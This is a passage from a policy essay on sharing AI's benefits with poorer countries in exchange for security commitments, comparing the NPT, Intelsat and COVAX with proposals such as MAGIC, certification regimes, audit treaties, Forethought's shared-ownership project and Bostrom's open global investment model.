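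Defenders of benefit sharing can fairly reply that elites capture part of almost every kind of aid, and that engineers in the capital may build things that others need. A Kenyan programmer with free compute might write an app that a village clinic uses. That is a reason to give her the compute, but the donor should check after a few years whether any clinic uses the app.

Cash can bypass local elites more easily, because a fund could send it straight to people's phones, leaving officials fewer chances to take a cut. But an outside body that pays millions of citizens directly also bypasses their elected government, and it still has to find people without phones. If the money reaches a family without electricity, they can spend it on school fees or a solar panel, whereas they couldn't use a free chatbot.

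## Agreements that exchange security commitments for benefits

A donor can stop giving at any time, but it has a reason to continue if it gets something valuable in return. Some writers therefore think that security and inclusion can support each other. Countries without frontier developers would accept limits on dangerous AI work, and in exchange the leading powers would give them a share of the benefits and perhaps a say in governance.

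The argument has three premises. Outsiders must have something to withhold, because otherwise the leading powers have no reason to offer them benefits. The leading powers must be able to deliver those benefits without spreading the danger. And each side must be able to check whether the other is keeping its promises.

A few countries can withhold things that AI developers need, such as Dutch chip-making machines or Korean memory chips. Others can refuse to join an agreement. If 20 countries ban unlicensed training of frontier models, a company can move its chips to a 21st, so even a small country's agreement matters if it has the electricity for a large data centre. *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, adds that outsiders who fear domination might steal model weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack data centres. It recommends offering them major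 benefits and credible promises that nobody will violate their sovereignty. By this reasoning, a country's bargaining power depends on how much danger it poses, so a country like Malawi has almost none.

### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments give nuclear material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and power generation. His "Atoms for Peace" speech led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, but the agency never became the large fuel bank he had described. Most help went directly between governments. The United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries that promised to use them peacefully.

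The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange more general. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they let inspectors check. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI commits all members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) reports that 191 states have joined.

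Many of the countries that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty received research reactors, isotopes for treating cancer, and training for their scientists, but far fewer got nuclear electricity. More than 50 years after the treaty took effect, South Africa is still the only African country with a working nuclear power station, because the treaty gives countries a right to nuclear energy but not the money to build reactors.

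Non-nuclear states also complain that the nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads. After India tested a bomb in 1974, the main exporting countries formed a group that restricts nuclear sales, on terms that most buyers had no part in writing. In 2008 the group exempted India, which has never signed the treaty. The exemption gave India access to trade that other countries had obtained by renouncing nuclear weapons.

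In the Pakistani magazine article *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, Ahmad (2026) writes that nuclear expertise "was leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction." Pakistan never joined the treaty either, so the sanctions against it didn't break the treaty's promises. But Ahmad's description fits any country that depends on a foreign supplier for fuel and parts.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably made the world safer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The promise of benefits is only part of the reason, because many countries also decided against nuclear weapons due to their cost and American military protection.

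Atoms for Peace spread some of the means to make nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. AI's benefits can be shared more safely, because a hospital, for example, can use a model over the internet without holding its weights. This protection is imperfect, since rivals can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and it disappears once a developer hands over the weights.

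Compliance is harder to check for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but the closest equivalent for AI is counting chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries that don't join would face restrictions on buying the most advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter and would let only members own or run chips that could lead to superintelligence. It notes that the nuclear treaty contains a weapon that already exists, while its own draft has to prevent the first superintelligence from being built. On this view, a single successful violation would defeat an AI treaty, whereas the nuclear treaty could survive North Korea's building a bomb.

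Chip counts also become less informative as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today will take about 10²¹ in ten years, and far fewer chips. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can still constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes an obstacle in past American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, where sharing complex safety technology took a lot of trust because each side risked exposing its secrets.

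Most of this work concerns whether outsiders are cheating, but outsiders would also need to check whether the leading powers are. A finance ministry can easily see whether a promised payment has arrived, but not whether another country's AI is breaking into its computers.

### Intelsat

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to build such a system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States chose to share in order to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that mainly served rich countries. Members invested money and paid to use the system. In return they got satellite service, a profit on their investment and free access to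 technical information. At first they also had to give up the option of building rival regional systems.

| Period | US share of votes |
|---|---|
| At the start, in 1964 | About 61% |
| Under the interim agreement, 1964 to 1973 | Never below 50.5% |
| Under the permanent agreement, from 1973 | At most 40% |
| After privatisation in 2001 | Governments no longer ran the system |

Forethought gives the United States' starting share of the votes as 60.1%, but that doesn't fit its other figures. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, which could have reduced a 60.1% share to 49.9%. The 1964 agreement gave the United States 61%, which could have fallen to 50.6%.

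The allies had some influence even in the early years. Fourteen types of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the Europeans on their own could only delay these decisions.

Developing countries had no part in the first negotiations. The US government expected them to want one vote per country, and within a month of passing its satellite law in August 1962, it decided to leave them out. They still benefited, because the Americans favoured satellites in a high, fixed orbit, which needed cheaper ground stations than AT&T's design, and the system reached every inhabited continent by 1969. Intelsat also couldn't charge poor countries more than rich ones, so when competition lowered prices in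 rich countries, poor ones paid less too. But rich countries lost interest after the Cold War, and Intelsat became a private company.

AI resembles satellites in that one country leads and the technology matters to both business and national power. But using satellites for telephone calls doesn't teach a country to build rockets, so Intelsat could share its main benefit at little risk. Intelsat also faced only a small Soviet rival, whereas China is a serious competitor in AI. America's allies have more to bargain with now, however, because American developers rely on Taiwanese and Dutch companies for their chips.

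### COVAX

COVAX was a scheme to buy covid-19 vaccines and distribute them among rich and poor countries. The World Health Organization (WHO), Gavi and CEPI, a fund for vaccine research, launched it in 2020, aiming to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. By then COVAX had delivered about 900 million, and fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received at least one dose from any source.

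Rich governments had signed their own contracts with manufacturers and got most of the early vaccine supply. COVAX depended heavily on one producer, the Serum Institute of India, and India held back exports for much of 2021 while people there were dying of the disease. Many donated doses arrived late or close to their expiry dates.

COVAX tests whether rich countries deliver promised benefits, although its recipients made no security commitments in exchange. Delivery should have been relatively easy, since a vaccine can't spread the disease and anyone can count doses, yet COVAX missed its target by more than half. A country gains little from being able to check a promise if it can do nothing when the other side breaks it.

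In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO because companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Withholding samples that others needed gave Indonesia the leverage to get the issue onto the agenda. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a system in which countries share flu samples and the manufacturers that use them commit to providing vaccines or other help in a pandemic. The system hasn't yet been tested in a flu pandemic.

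Computing time can run short, as vaccine doses did, and the countries that host data centres could then put their own people first. Other benefits of AI, such as the formula for a new drug discovered with it, can't run out.

### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest exchange. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people. Only one international laboratory could lawfully develop the most advanced AI. Member countries would require cloud companies to refuse any training run outside the laboratory above a limit, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, and would not sell AI chips to countries that stayed out.

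MAGIC would begin with systems for specific scientific problems, such as finding new medicines, and share the discoveries with all its members. It would move on to general-purpose systems only if it could make them safe, and would then share the profits, though the proposal doesn't include a formula for dividing them. The suggested limit is also out of date. It is a hundredth of the threshold in President Biden's order, so a consortium founded today would have to ban many models already in use or choose a higher limit.

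Hausenloy and colleagues admit that "inclusion may pose a direct tradeoff with security", since a laboratory that recruits from everywhere is harder to protect from spies. They propose letting as many countries as possible join the ban but allowing only a few carefully vetted people to do the advanced research. The vetting would consider expertise, conflicts of interest, security and, where possible, international representation.

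This is a good answer on protection and a share of the benefits, because a country can receive a new medicine without having a scientist in the laboratory. It is less convincing on giving countries a say, because a government could obey the ban for decades without influencing what the laboratory built, and the proposal has no voting rules to prevent this.

### Certification and a treaty with audits

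Other proposals leave development with companies. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulators meet agreed standards. They model it partly on the UN's aviation agency, which audits national regulators, not individual airlines. Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

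To be certified, a country might have to write these trade restrictions into its own law. Governments usually find it politically difficult to punish a violator, but such a law would make punishment the default, so it would take political effort to avoid imposing it.

A poor country wouldn't need to build its own technical agency, because the organisation could monitor companies on its behalf. There is an encouraging example in aviation, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan after a 2016 audit of the country to train staff and help fix the problems it found.

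The main reward for joining is continued access to markets, which may feel more like a threat than a benefit. A shirt factory in Dhaka that planned its production with a model from an uncertified country could lose its European customers. Trager and colleagues also want an international body to share safe AI technology, but they describe the trade penalties in much more detail.

Having each country's own regulator inspect its companies protects trade secrets. This precaution makes sense because some states are reportedly believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets. But it also means that a Kenyan official, for example, would have to trust American inspectors' reports on American companies.

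Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty requiring audits of any model above a compute threshold. The audits would cover the model's capabilities and its developer's security and management. If they led a network of government AI safety institutes to judge the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and both the United States and China would need to join. Unlike MAGIC, it would make no exception for an international laboratory.

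Choosing the threshold would be difficult. Thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Their study leaves out global inequality and treats benefit sharing mainly as a way to attract members, so the agreement they propose is closer to an ordinary safety agreement than to an exchange of security commitments for benefits.

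### Shared ownership

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the exchange most explicitly. Nine founding countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would pay one or more companies to build AGI, and would ban frontier training outside the project. Any other country that stopped frontier training would get cheap but restricted access to the models, trade in AI products, some free equity, and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate that country's sovereignty. A country that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought describes the note as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

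The United States would have 52% of the equity and votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would have 15% between them, giving the nine founders 67% in total, enough to make even major decisions without anyone else's vote.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. Voting rights could depend on security commitments. In Bostrom's example, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with ten or 1,000 votes each. The host government would still regulate the companies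 and would promise not to seize them.

| Proposal | Who joins | Who controls it | Who benefits | Who is barred from the most dangerous work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Countries that ban large training runs | Member states, with no voting rules yet | Members | Everyone outside the laboratory |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Countries that meet the standards | A mixed board and national regulators | Certified countries, mainly through trade | Unlicensed companies |
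| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | States, including the US and China | A network of safety institutes | Everyone, through lower risk | Developers that fail an audit |
| Intelsat-style project (Forethought) | Nine founders, then other investors | Mainly the US | Investors, and countries that stop frontier training | Everyone outside the project |
| Open global investment (Bostrom) | Anyone who can buy shares | Shareholders and the host government | Shareholders and taxpayers | Whoever the host government excludes |

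MAGIC and the conditional treaty suit a world where the greatest danger is losing control of AI, because they can stop development altogether. Bostrom's model is the easiest to start, because it uses existing company law, but it restrains people the least. Certification is in between. It could cover discrimination as well as catastrophic risks, and it is the only one of the five with a detailed plan to help poor countries comply.

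### What happens if the stronger side breaks its promise

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. A country that agrees to forgo advanced AI could end up in a similar position, because it would lose its bargaining power by keeping its side of the agreement.

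AI benefits are also easy to withdraw. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) discusses one example, the June shutdown. A treaty could make such withdrawals illegal, but a company would probably obey its own government before any dispute over international law was settled.

Forethought proposes a technical solution to this problem. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, which could be unlocked only with the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Bostrom suggests data centres that run only while enough countries send an approval signal. These ideas are promising, but half of the data centres in Forethought's plan would be in the United States, where engineers might have time to remove the switches.

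The switches would also protect only the countries that had them. Bangladesh would have none under Forethought's plan, so it would have to rely on the Netherlands or Canada to shut down a trillion-dollar project on its behalf. Giving a few keys to countries outside the founding group would be an easy improvement, provided that no single country could use its key alone.

### Late benefits

Countries would have to stop training frontier models immediately, but the largest profits might not come for many years. Suppose a government turns away a data centre worth $100 million a year because the owner wants to train unlicensed models there. In return, the leading powers promise it $1 billion a year, starting in ten years. If there is a 10% chance each year that they will abandon the agreement, the agreement has a 35% chance of lasting until the first payment. If the yearly chance is 25%, that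 falls to 6%, and the payments have an expected value of at most $56 million a year, less than the $100 million a year the government gave up.

Intelsat's members dealt with a similar problem by signing a temporary agreement and fixing a date to renegotiate. This worked because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the allies could count on a stronger position later. Forethought also wants its AGI agreement to be temporary, with permanent terms by 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first. But the leading country might be far stronger by then and have little reason to be generous. Outsiders would be wiser to ask for more at the start, in benefits that nobody can take back, such as trained engineers and a power grid.

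### Who can afford the shares

Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, but compares his model with the alternative of an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates that world share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans, and by nobody else, would score 0.96.

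The comparison supports Bostrom's claim that nationalising AI would exclude most of humanity, but it doesn't show that open investment would include them. People with no savings would own nothing in either case, and extra votes for each share give no influence to a country whose citizens hold no shares. Shares in AI companies are also probably distributed more unequally than shares in general, because founders and early investors own so much of them. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for the poor, which would help if those purchases were funded.

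Forethought's plan gives poor countries free equity. It reserves 10% of the project for countries in good standing, with half split equally among them and half split by population. If every UN member qualified, Bangladesh would get about 0.13%. If the project were worth $10 trillion, that stake would be worth about $13 billion, or $75 per Bangladeshi. The American stake would be worth about $15,000 per person, though the United States would have to invest money to get it. Even so, $75 per person would be more than most current benefit-sharing schemes could offer.

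### Moves towards such terms in 2026

None of these proposals has become a treaty. Any exchange would need the verification that Altman and Amodei called for at the UN in September. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping was a reminder that outsiders would want to know what they would get in return.

The US government prefers separate deals to a general agreement. Ahmad describes its offer as a package of American AI technology for partners that accept American terms and export controls. Partners exchange security commitments for access, but the US writes the terms and can change them. China offers benefits with fewer visible conditions. In July Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, an average of seven or eight a year for each of the 134 countries in the developing world's main negotiating group at the UN.

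Companies have also made smaller exchanges. Glasswing's newer partners had to accept security requirements to get access to Mythos, and Anthropic made its promises to the US government around the time the June restrictions ended. Foreign customers stood to gain a lot from that settlement but did not take part in negotiating it.

Anthropic's planned share sale is a step towards Bostrom's model. A pension fund in Nairobi could buy part of the company and keep any profits even if the US government cut off Kenya's access to Anthropic's AI, although the fund couldn't outvote the founders.
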